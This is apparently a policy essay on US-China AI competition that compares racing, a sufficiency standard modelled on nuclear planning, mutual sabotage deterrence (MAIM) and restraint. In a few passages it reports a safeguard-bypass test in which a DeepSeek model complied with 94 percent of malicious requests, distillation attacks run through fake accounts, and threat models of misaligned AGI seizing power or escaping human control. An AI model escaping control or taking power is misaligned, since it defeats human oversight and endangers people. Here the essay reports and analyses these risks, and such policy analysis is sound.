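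In war, a military that is behind in AI has less time to react. Hegseth's strategy calls military AI a race in which "speed wins". One of its projects is meant to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years", and its overall aim is to update American systems faster than an enemy can adapt. An army that updated more slowly would prepare for one version of the enemy's software and then face a newer one. Anthropic similarly says that a government with a new AI capability could field it "in weeks, not years", and that the Chinese military already uses models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

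This claim has much less evidence behind it than the one about cyberattack. Neither Hegseth nor Anthropic estimates how much worse an army would fight with a model six months older than its enemy's. The Royal Navy's experience with carriers suggests that an army that has reorganised around last year's model could well beat one that has the newest model but uses it badly.

The economic argument concerns years or decades. In January 2026, the president's Council of Economic Advisers asked in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* whether AI might separate rich and poor countries as the Industrial Revolution did. The council collected estimates of how much AI will add to economic output, ranging from about 1 percent to more than 45 percent. Goldman Sachs, near the middle, expects 7 percent after ten years. By comparison, a 2010 study credited the earlier revolution in information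 technology with raising American output by about 14 percent.

Nearly all of these figures describe a rise in the level of output, which does not compound. If the United States gained the whole 7 percent and China gained nothing, the American economy would end the decade 7 percent larger relative to China's than it otherwise would have been. If China received the same gain six months late, the difference would be about a third of 1 percent. The council also points out that productivity gains come long after the investment, and attributes much of the growth of the 1990s to technology that companies bought in the 1970s and 1980s.

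The exception is economist Robin Hanson's 2001 estimate that an economy in which AI could do every human task would grow by 45 percent a year. If two economies started equal and one grew at that rate while the other grew at 5 percent, the first would be five times as large after five years. But if the second reached the faster rate after six months, it would be only about 15 percent smaller, and that proportion would then stay the same. The compounding argument therefore holds only if AI can replace most human labour and the laggard stays behind for years or never catches up. The council excluded AI of that kind from its analysis.

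The last danger is that a country may have to use AI on someone else's terms. Anthropic expects the political systems that produce the best AI to shape the rules for its use everywhere. It also worries that the Chinese technology companies Huawei and Alibaba could run data centres around the world, which would give Chinese leaders influence over the countries that depend on them. Those countries would lose control gradually, as they signed more contracts, but would probably be slow to regain it, because a country that has built its public services on one supplier's systems cannot easily replace them.

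Some people in China have the same fear about American companies. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a blog post by DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu, who dreads a future in which a few companies control the best AI models and everyone else has to use weak ones. Anthropic is the company he least wants in control.

Having the most capable model may not do much to win this contest. In a report, JPMorganChase describes China's strategy as deploying low-cost, "good enough" models at scale and exporting them aggressively, while the United States concentrates on the frontier. In AISI's tests, a long hacking exercise cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model did not get as far, but many customers don't need the most capable model.

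### A race with no finish line

In 2023, tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause training the most powerful models for at least six months. Prasad and Welch replied in *AI Race*, published by the newsletter ChinaTalk, that even a short pause would be dangerous because the race with China is "indefinite". A definite race, such as a marathon, has a finish line, only the final order counts, and the result is permanent. In an indefinite race, which has no finish line, a competitor can reverse any loss, but its position matters at every moment because a rival can exploit a temporary weakness.

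Their historical example is the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War. In 1906, Britain unveiled HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship with far more guns than its peers, and both countries then built more ships like it. Neither could win the race with a single ship, because the other could always build more, but each still feared being behind in any given year.

Prasad and Welch suggest that if China caught up with the United States in AI but did not expect to stay level, President Xi Jinping might decide to attack Taiwan before China fell behind again. They borrow the phrase "temporal claustrophobia" from the historian Nick Mulder, who uses it for the now-or-never pressure on leaders who expect their position to get worse. One of his examples is Japan, whose leaders attacked the United States in late 1941 partly because they thought their dependence on it would only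 increase.

This supports a steady American lead over one that comes and goes. But the Japanese example also points to a danger in pulling further ahead. Leaders feel temporal claustrophobia when they expect to lose ground, and a policy designed to put China a year or two behind gives Chinese leaders a reason to expect that. Prasad and Welch treat American superiority as a deterrent. It may be one once it exists, but China could have more reason to act early while the United States is still building it.

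Their naval example also shows how hard it is to know what to match. An editor's note in the article points out that the navies of the time invested too little in submarines. A country that had matched its rival's dreadnoughts exactly would still have been unprepared for submarine warfare.

Political scientist Sarah Kreps defends speed on different grounds. In her chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, she argues that the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous. Governments cannot tell how capable a rival's systems are or how the rival plans to use them, so they assume the worst, build more, and may even strike first to avoid facing a stronger enemy later. She compares this to the years from 1945 to 1962,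 when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises while knowing little about each other. Faster development, she argues, would shorten the dangerous period. Once AGI existed, governments could use it to simulate how a blockade or sanctions might escalate, and they would be less likely to misread one another.

Kreps makes this conditional on governments and companies being able to follow each other's progress through published test results, estimates of computing power and similar signs. Her argument seems to depend more on this condition than on speed. In the 1960s, satellite photographs reduced American uncertainty about Soviet missiles, which building missiles faster would not have done. But a country trying to stay ahead has good reasons to hide what it has, and Kreps concedes that the more open side may end up at a disadvantage.

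Kreps's case also depends on full AGI being 15 to 30 years away, so that haste could save a decade or more of uncertainty. Miles Brundage, who wrote the opposing chapter, expects that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every valuable task that people do on a computer, and do it better and more cheaply. If he is right, the ambiguous period will be short anyway, and further haste would mostly reduce the time for testing. He notes that AI companies now often give outside testers days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier they sometimes held models back for many months. Even if Kreps is right throughout, her argument supports both countries moving quickly and openly rather than an American lead, and it counts against cutting off China's chips.

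### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic published *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership* on 14 May 2026. The company has a commercial stake because it sells access to its models, Chinese companies offer cheaper ones, and the measures it recommends would hold those competitors back. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* observed that the paper appeared during Trump's visit to China and while Congress was debating chip exports. Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, called it "inexplicably ill-timed" in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) and complained that the company was advising Washington to slow China down instead of calling for cooperation.

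Anthropic expects "transformative" AI by 2028, which it likens to a country of geniuses in a data centre. It argues that the United States is very far ahead in compute but only slightly ahead in models. It cites an estimate that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. Yet the best Chinese models were only some months behind. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months in the first part of 2026.

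The company attributes the difference to two workarounds. Chinese developers obtain American chips through smugglers or rent them in data centres outside China. They also carry out what Anthropic calls distillation attacks, in which they use large numbers of fake accounts to collect an American model's answers and train their own models on them. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

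In the first scenario for 2028, the United States has closed both routes. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, and the lead is growing. American AI runs most of the world economy. Democracies use the time to repair their software and write the rules for AI, and the American advantage deters aggression. The lead also attracts allies and talented researchers, who help extend it.

In the second scenario, the United States has left the routes open or loosened its controls. Chinese models are a few months behind, but China has put them to use faster across its economy and armed forces. Its hackers have broken into more of the infrastructure that the United States and most other countries depend on. Chinese data centres have spread through poorer countries, filled with older chips and cheaper models.

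To bring about the first scenario, Anthropic recommends that the government tighten and enforce controls on smuggled chips, foreign data centres and chipmaking equipment. It also recommends that the government make clear that distillation attacks are illegal, help American companies share information about them, and promote exports of American AI. Only promoting exports is an attempt to outpace China, while the other measures aim to deny it technology.

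The Chinese models in the second scenario are about as far behind as Chinese models were when Anthropic published the paper, so the outcome it warns against is largely today's lag carried forward to a time when AI is much more powerful. The worry is coherent, since a lag of a few months means a larger capability gap when progress is faster. But Anthropic gives no calculation, like the table McNamara's staff had, to show why a lead of 12 to 24 months would be enough, or what the United States could do with a lead of 12 months that it could not do with six. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a marginal lead in models would turn into military domination.

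Anthropic agrees with Prasad and Welch that the race has no finish line, but it also wants to "lock in" a lead and calls 2026 a "breakaway opportunity". These positions are compatible if being ahead makes it easier to get further ahead. Anthropic thinks it does, because companies with more compute can run more experiments, find better methods, and use the resulting models to build the next ones. There is a separate dispute over whether such a lead could become decisive.

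The company also argues that a close race makes AI less safe, because competitors feel pressure to release models before testing them properly and governments hesitate to regulate. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In an American government test that used a common method of bypassing safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. A comfortable lead would relieve the pressure, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had already proposed using part of a lead for safety work. By June 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic was also urging its rivals to accept a form of AI arms control.

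### Ding's objections, and possible replies

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies how technologies spread, attacked seven of the paper's assumptions in his newsletter, ChinAI. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* mocks the company as a church with an unshakeable creed, but it also makes a serious argument about timing, which weakens the military and economic parts of Anthropic's case the most.

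Ding denies that armies can absorb new AI in weeks. He has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, and found that each took a long time to spread through economies and armed forces. Electricity changed armies over decades, mostly through communications, transport and logistics, and less through spectacular weapons. He thinks AI that helps to build AI will follow the same pattern. When three engineers at OpenAI built a product without writing any code by hand, they had to redesign their own jobs, and for a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work. An army or economy would face the same problem on a far larger scale.

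The best reply is that some uses of AI need very little reorganisation. An army that already runs one model can replace it with a newer one much faster than it could adopt its first, and the American armed forces now have orders to do so within 30 days. Hacking needs even less reorganisation. In September 2026 Anthropic described a Chinese-speaking group that had used Claude to find several unknown flaws in a major security product, and said that two of the group's members were undergraduates. Ding's history is persuasive about factories and armies, but it has little bearing on how much damage a few people with a very capable model can do by hacking.

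Ding also doubts the two-year deadline, because he has heard since 2017 that AGI is two years away. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and the new paper puts it at 2028. If the effects on national power are ten years off, the drawbacks of export controls matter more, because China would have time to build its own chips and escape the controls.

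A reader commenting on the article fairly criticized Ding for not taking seriously the chance of rapid, massive improvement. A forecast can be a year or two early and still be roughly right, and in April 2026, a month before Anthropic's paper appeared, AISI recorded some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen. Still, Ding's point about chips holds for anyone who is unsure of the date. A policy that works only if transformative AI arrives by 2028 is a gamble, and its supporters ought to say what they would do in 2032 if it still had not arrived.

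Ding thinks the United States would make better use of near-equal models than China, the opposite of what Anthropic's second scenario assumes. Chinese businesses have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate, despite strong suppliers such as Alibaba, and Ding finds that China also lags well behind in sharing technology between civilian companies and the military. Anthropic could answer that the Chinese government has since made adoption a national priority, and that cheap open models remove some obstacles. JPMorganChase's account of Chinese strategy supports the first point, but it doesn't show that adoption has risen. Ding has the better evidence for now. If he is right, the United States could let China match its models and still get more out of AI, which weakens the case for outpacing China.

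Ding calls the choice between democratic and authoritarian AI a false one. He thinks that expecting Chinese AI to spread dictatorship repeats, in reverse, the mistake of expecting the internet to spread democracy. The two countries' AI is also hard to separate. The American company Perplexity has offered its customers Chinese models, including a DeepSeek model that it had retrained to remove the censorship. Anthropic presents its scenarios as hypothetical, so it could accept that others are possible and still claim, more narrowly, that strong AI would let the Chinese government watch and punish its own citizens with fewer human enforcers. That claim is plausible, but it concerns people in China far more than American security. Customers can retrain an open model but can do little about who owns the data centre, so the worry about foreign influence through Huawei and Alibaba is better founded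 than the worry about models.

He concedes part of the warning about Mythos. Chinese rules on reporting software flaws might require a company to tell the government first about the flaws such a model finds, though the rules are ambiguous and officials may be unable to handle the volume. But he doubts that AI helps attackers more than defenders, and notes that many of Firefox's systems turned out to be fairly well protected. Anthropic's supporters can reply that even if defenders benefit more in the end, they benefit only after finding and fixing the flaws, and that until then it matters which country gets the model first.

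Ding remarks that Anthropic is badly placed to complain about distillation because it paid $1.5 billion to settle accusations of pirating half a million books. He also cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's warning that broad rules against distillation could hurt American developers. The settlement affects Anthropic's standing to complain, but not whether distillation narrows the gap. Anthropic's figure of 16 million exchanges doesn't show whether it does, because it measures how much Chinese companies took, not how much their models improved.

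Finally, Ding is not convinced that a large American lead would make AI safer. He cites a theoretical paper by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues in which adding competitors can make a race more or less dangerous, depending on conditions. The model concerns the number of competitors, so it does not directly answer Anthropic's claim about the distance between them. Brundage offers a better argument for Anthropic's claim by pointing out that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say the company may relax its safeguards if others do. But those three companies compete with one another as well as with China. In Anthropic's first scenario, the few companies at the frontier are all American, and nothing in the scenario would stop them from racing each other.

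Ding adds that tighter chip controls would make it harder to cooperate with China on safety, especially if the two countries ever wanted to verify an agreement using devices built into the chips. Anthropic maintains that China will engage more productively when the United States is far ahead, but offers no example. Zhao attributes China's growing nuclear arsenal to a fear of looking weak, which suggests that a country in China's position may prefer to catch up before engaging.

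## The case for a sufficiency standard in AI

A sufficiency standard for American AI would need a list of national security tasks, with a stopping point for each. Writers on AI more often defend part of this standard than all of it, and they tend to combine it with some degree of matching China, so making the full case means putting their partial arguments together.

Two proposals from RAND come fairly close to a sufficiency standard. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop counters to its adversaries' AI-enabled forces, so that it avoids disaster whatever course the technology takes. Their strategy does not aim to win the race to AGI or to slow it. Like McNamara, they start from what the country has to survive. But McNamara also used his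 standard to refuse requests for more missiles, whereas Frelinger and Mueller want to avoid disrupting American technological progress.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr calls his version Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also improve its intelligence on Chinese AI, keep investing so that it does not fall decisively behind, and above all make its society harder to disrupt. Mazarr compares this resilience to a second-strike capability. The essay includes a summary that he had ChatGPT write and then endorsed. It describes AI investment "sufficient to avoid decisive technological disadvantage", which is very nearly a sufficiency standard. Elsewhere, though, he recommends "staying even in AI progress", which is parity, so he mixes the two standards much as Nixon's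 officials did.

### Enough for what?

The best argument for sufficiency is that a military lead is hard to turn into a permanent advantage. According to the Lawfare article that disputes the race framing, a country could permanently win a military AI race only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. If the United States would not do any of these things to China, it needs another way to justify the cost of military AI beyond what deterrence and defence require.

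Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, makes a related argument in reply to Dario Amodei. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei warned that Chinese projects with a lead in AI could dominate democracies militarily, such as by using AI-driven drones. Bauschard agrees that democracies need "enough technological, economic, and military capability to deter aggression" and defend themselves, but he asks what the lead would be in. He lists a dozen possibilities, including cyber defence, robotics, manufacturing and technical education, and notes that different countries could lead in different ones. For example, an American model might solve the hardest mathematics problems while Chinese systems ran in more factories, vehicles and hospitals.

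Bauschard argues that a gap matters when it changes what one country can do to the other. A gap would be serious if China could use AI to attack American weapons and infrastructure, and American systems could not detect the attacks, counter them or recover from them. To distinguish such a gap from a leaderboard position, he would check whether the advantage holds outside a benchmark, defeats the other side's countermeasures, and would outlast the next model release. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, similarly count at least five races between the two countries, including those to bring AI into the economy and into national security organisations.

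Bauschard doesn't hold strictly to a sufficiency standard. He thinks the United States should broadly keep pace with China, and if China built better drones, he would want American drones and defences that could counter them. What he counts as enough therefore depends on China's drones, but not on the size of its whole AI effort. He gives no quantities, so someone would still have to decide how many drones the United States needs and how good they must be.

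Bauschard is more persuasive on the scenario that most worries supporters of a US lead, in which AI becomes so powerful that factories, energy and alliances no longer matter much. He asks why anyone assumes the United States would still control such a system. Amodei himself warns in the same essay that increasingly autonomous AI could escape human control.

The history of nuclear weapons offers some support for accepting second place. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen writes that the Second World War would have turned out differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb first. He finds it less clear that coming second, or even third or fourth, made as much difference during the Cold War. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after the United States and China nineteen years after, and both ended up with a deterrent. But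 being late left China without one during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1955, when American leaders threatened to use nuclear weapons against it.

Roggeveen leaves open whether AI will follow the Cold War pattern. He thinks it depends on whether AI turns out to be a weapon that eclipses nuclear ones, and on whether the United States and China are fighting for survival or competing for advantage. His comparison supports sufficiency only if the rivalry stays more like the Cold War than the Second World War.

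### A test for four tasks

Suppose a president ordered officials to write a sufficiency standard for AI. They might choose four tasks and set a test for each:

| Task | What would count as enough | Who could measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep nuclear retaliation secure | After the worst AI-assisted attack that planners find plausible, 400 warheads still reach their targets | US Strategic Command, with estimates from the Navy and the intelligence agencies |
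| Defend networks | Power, water and payment companies fix serious flaws before attackers have a model that can find them, and restore service within 48 hours of a successful attack | The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, using hired hackers equipped with the best models |
| Field useful military AI | Units complete set missions in exercises against an opponent equipped like the Chinese armed forces | The Pentagon's office for operational testing |
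| Recover from a rival's breakthrough | The country can function and defend itself for as long as American developers need to catch up | Intelligence agencies for the time needed, war-gamers for the country's endurance |

The 400 warheads are McNamara's old figure, and the 48 hours are only an illustration.

Planners could state the nuclear test as a formula. The United States has N warheads, of which a share s survives an attack. A share c of the survivors receives the order to launch, and a share p of those reaches the target, so the number delivered is N × s × c × p. If s is 0.5, c is 1 and p is 0.8, a force of 1,000 delivers 400, as before. If AI then helped China find submarines by sifting sensor data, and s fell to 0.4, the same force would deliver only 320. The United States could get back to 400 by hiding its submarines better or by expanding its force to 1,250 warheads. But if China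 built the world's best model and none of the three shares changed, the United States would not need to respond.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives reasons to think that even an early superintelligence would struggle to reduce the number of surviving warheads to zero. A country can protect its nuclear command systems from disabling cyberattacks by cutting them off from outside networks. Swarms of tiny drones might try to jam missile launchers, but they would probably miss some, and dozens of warheads could remain. Dozens would fail McNamara's test, but would far exceed the ten bombs on ten cities that Bundy thought no real leader would accept. By either standard, most of the remedies are quieter submarines and isolated command links, so nuclear deterrence gives the United States little reason to match Chinese models.

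Defending networks depends much more on China's progress. After American defenders get a new model, a company is exposed if attackers get one as good before the company has found and fixed the flaws it reveals. According to Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Anthropic expected others to match its Mythos model within 6 to 18 months. A power company that needs nine months to find and fix its flaws would be exposed for three months if attackers caught up in six, and not at all if they took longer than nine. If China had the better model, attackers would have it first, and even a company that fixed flaws instantly would be exposed for a while.

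American defenders need a model about as good as the attackers' best, which amounts to matching in one capability. Ferguson also quotes the analyst Naveen Krishnan, who points out that a defender has to find and patch every exploitable flaw, while an attacker has to find only one. No company can pass a test that demands perfection, so the test has to include restoring service after an attack. The government would also need to spend more on measurement. In June 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates AI models, had a budget of $10 million, less than some leading companies pay one senior researcher.

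A military's other resources may limit how much it gains from better AI. Ferguson reports that the Pentagon said it struck more than 2,000 targets in four days of the war with Iran, using a targeting system from the data company Palantir along with Anthropic's Claude. He thinks such reports almost certainly exaggerate the importance of AI. He also notes that the United States used up an alarming share of its stocks of some munitions, and that AI seemed to offer no good answer when Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz. Once software can pick targets faster than factories can supply missiles, even faster software adds little, and an army could reach that point well before it had the best model in the world.

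The Pentagon's emphasis on speed leaves no such stopping point, because it assumes that the side that learns and fields the fastest wins, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China’s Diffusion Model* (2026). The exercise in the table partly meets this objection. Testers would give the opposing force new equipment whenever China's forces got it, so a unit that passed in March might fail in September. China can also benefit from reaching a sufficient level. In The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model*, the former defence and intelligence official Aaron Estes warns that once Chinese models are "good enough", the advantage shifts elsewhere.

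The fourth task is the hardest to test, because nobody can measure a breakthrough that has not happened. Jackson (2026) gives some reason for optimism. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, he describes AI competition as partly a marathon, in which countries accumulate the gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. In plausible middling scenarios, a country that lost the sprint to advanced AI could still pull ahead later if it managed that harm somewhat better than its rival.

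Catching up might also be quick. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that competitors can and will replicate AGI, and notes that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. But four years could be a long time to hold out against a rival with far better AI. And a country can catch up quickly only if it already has skilled researchers, plenty of compute and models near the frontier. Being able to catch up quickly may therefore require a frontier programme nearly as large as one built to match China, and even that might not be enough if AI capability never plateaus.

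If China doubled the compute it uses for AI, the nuclear result would probably stay the same, and the military result would change only when the new compute led to better weapons or tactics. The results for networks and recovery could get worse within months. Even then, the cheapest response might be to pay water companies to fix their software faster.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is the most complete attempt to apply deterrence to AI. It proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The sabotage would stop a breakthrough before anyone had to recover from it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Eric Schmidt had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence,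 and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that a bid for dominance would take the form of an "intelligence recursion", in which many AIs do AI research without human researchers and each generation builds a better one. Rivals would have reason to fear this because the leading state could use the resulting superintelligence to dominate them, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. They would therefore start by covertly sabotaging training runs. If that failed, they could move on to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and eventually wider hostilities. A government that expected this response would hold back or agree to inspections.

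Under MAIM, a state needs the means to detect and disable a rival's project, but not an equal project of its own. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published alongside the proposal, uses Russia as an example. Vladimir Putin has little chance of getting superintelligence first, but he could still threaten to sabotage the Americans if they came close. The article recommends that the United States expand its capacity for cyberattacks and for surveillance of adversaries' AI programmes. It also recommends chip export controls and more American chip manufacturing. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore apply the sufficiency standard only to deterrence. They want the United States to keep competing in everything else and would not be content with a weaker American industry.

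Assured destruction depended on missiles that could survive a first strike, whereas MAIM depends on data centres staying vulnerable. Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses Cold War logic because it makes the first strike a standing part of the system. Replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept that the two systems differ. They describe MAIM as preemption, similar to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, and say they drew the parallel with nuclear weapons for teaching purposes.

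The difference also makes it harder to say how much sabotage capability is enough. Data centres are more like missile silos than cities as targets, because a rival can add more, spread them out or harden them. A state that wanted to be sure of disabling its rival's AI would need more spies and weapons as the rival built more, so it would be back to a kind of matching.

### Would mutual sabotage work?

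In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence reliable and find that MAIM clearly lacks four and may lack the other three. One of the missing features is a clear line that a country must not cross. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a country can approach superintelligence through many small steps, none of which seems worth a war.

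In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that developers themselves can't predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and that a model can gain abilities after training. A foreign government would have to judge these abilities from outside. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but Abecassis finds this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish activity it can't see without those inspections.

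Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion is a usable line, and that by most projections it would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They also argue that vague lines can deter. American generals have said that they might answer a destructive enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. This example supports their argument less than they suggest, because everyone would notice if the power grid failed, but a rival's researchers could hand their work over to AI gradually and in private.

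Analysts also disagree about how much damage sabotage could do. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. If someone corrupts an AI model, its developers can restore a saved copy. In tabletop exercises he describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both but stopped neither. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubted that the threat was credible at all. As Mazarr later put it, neither country can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

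Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to be easily put underground, that most AI companies have lax security, and that states could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years. They want MAIM to delay dangerous projects only for some years, until states can verify an agreement. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also expects this kind of deterrence to slow AI progress without permanently halting it.

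Delaying a rival may be more useful than the critics suggest. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States. If that were still true, sabotage that delayed American developers by six months could let China catch up. In the comments on their article, a defender of MAIM similarly argues that a country can narrow the gap by stealing its rival's model, without destroying anything. But sabotage becomes less useful as the target's security improves. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, the only threat left would be a missile strike, which would make the arrangement dangerously unstable.

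Even a workable threat might fail to deter. Rehman and colleagues observed that a state loses its programme whether it stops or a rival destroys it, so it may as well continue and hope that no attack comes. They also feared that each side would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia" and might start a war over a misreading. A country that carried out the threat could face terrible retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney cited the 2018 American nuclear posture review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

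Hendrycks and Khoja think these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist even without MAIM. The simplest model in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* partly supports this view. In that model, the United States and China choose their policies only once, and they sabotage each other even though both economies would grow faster if they cooperated. If sabotage is likely anyway, agreed warnings and a gradual series of steps could make it less dangerous. But a public doctrine of sabotage would also encourage each country to prepare attacks on the other's data centres years in advance, and an opponent who discovered those preparations could easily mistake them for the start of a war.

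Delaney later quantified the argument. He gave a 70 percent chance that China would expect to be left almost powerless if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, he thought it 60 percent likely that China would use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and 60 percent likely that the United States would then back down. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. These are one analyst's guesses, but a country whose security depended on MAIM would want much better odds. A government following a sufficiency standard would do better to rely on the resilience that Mazarr recommends and treat sabotage as a last resort.

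### What scholars accept in the nuclear analogy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Researchers in these works generally accept that both technologies came from scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, and matter greatly to the balance of power. Many also choose the comparison because they know of no better precedent for a technology that could cause global harm.

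They tend to reject the idea that AI competition as a whole is an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology used throughout the economy, though they think its military applications could lead to arms races. They also doubt that governments can simply copy nuclear institutions such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. Software is harder to monitor than uranium, AI changes faster than institutions do, and private companies do most of the work. No event has persuaded governments of the danger of AI as Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons.

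Hatz thinks the analogy remains useful despite these differences because it provides concepts such as deterrence and stability, as well as examples of failed policies to avoid, and makes bold proposals easier to discuss. None of these uses requires AI to resemble nuclear weapons closely. But a sufficiency standard also uses McNamara's method of calculating a stopping point, which works for AI only if the conditions that made nuclear sufficiency workable hold for AI too.

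In a study that Hatz reviews, Stafford and colleagues modelled technology races by combining the nuclear security dilemma with features of commercial innovation. They found that races are particularly dangerous when the competitors are closely matched. If that is right, the United States could meet all four of its own tests and still make the race riskier by letting China catch up.

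## The case for restraint

A government that passed all four tests of a sufficiency standard could still develop frontier AI as fast as it liked, and one that failed a test would have a reason to speed up. Supporters of restraint object to racing in both cases because they think it is harmful in itself, even to the winner.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum count a country as racing if its main aim in frontier AI is to reach AGI before anyone else. Such a country avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum judge this policy by national self-interest alone. For much of their argument, they accept what its supporters believe, including that AGI could bring a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on every rival.

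Even then, they argue, the winner would face several dangers, each of which could kill 100 million people or do comparable harm. AGI with the wrong goals might take power. Someone in control of obedient AGI might use it to dominate the world. A rival might go to war to stop the winner. A series of AI-driven shocks might break down one part of society after another. Or people might gradually hand decisions over to AI, because their competitors were doing so, until they could no longer take them back. Technical work on AI's goals directly addresses only the first of these dangers. The rest require laws, treaties and institutions, and a race uses up the time needed to create them. Coming first doesn't end the danger, because most of these things could still happen years after the first AGI.

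In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe three dangers: a rival could overtake the United States, the race could set off a war, or humanity could lose control of AI.

### Being overtaken

At most one country can win a race to superintelligence, and Rendall and colleagues see no guarantee that it would be the United States. They think China does not yet seem determined to get there first, though other analysts disagree. If American leaders keep acting as though it is, Chinese leaders may decide that they have to compete in earnest, and the United States might then lose to a determined opponent it had created.

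Rendall and colleagues are not sure that the United States is racing consistently either. It has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They also cite analysts who think espionage would make any lead short-lived. According to *Against racing to AGI*, observers generally put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five can stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state, so a runner-up could steal the leader's model instead of building its own.

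But if theft keeps the rivals close, being overtaken matters less, because the country that falls behind can soon catch up. If theft does not keep them close, falling behind could be disastrous, and a government that believes the race has already begun has a reason to speed up. The risk of losing is therefore a better argument against starting a race than against competing in one that is already under way.

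### Setting off a war

As armies automate, commanders have less time to think in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues fear that a government might eventually let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand" system, and a weaker state that was losing ground might find something similar attractive. Several governments have given assurances that seem to rule this out. Rendall and colleagues concede that AI might decide more rationally than people, but they add that it might also miss things people grasp intuitively, and that an enemy might learn to manipulate it. They cite the strategist Kenneth Payne, who thinks an AI programmed to assume rational opponents could have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

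Because AI capability is much harder to measure than a missile force, two governments might each believe they would win a war. One might enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already hacked its systems.

Leaders may also fear that a rival's superintelligence is about to make their nuclear deterrent useless. Like Delaney, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that superintelligence could do this. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that nobody could test an attack on a nuclear deterrent in the real world, and that the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random or deliver them by other means. Rendall and colleagues reply that even a groundless fear could make a government quick to attack.

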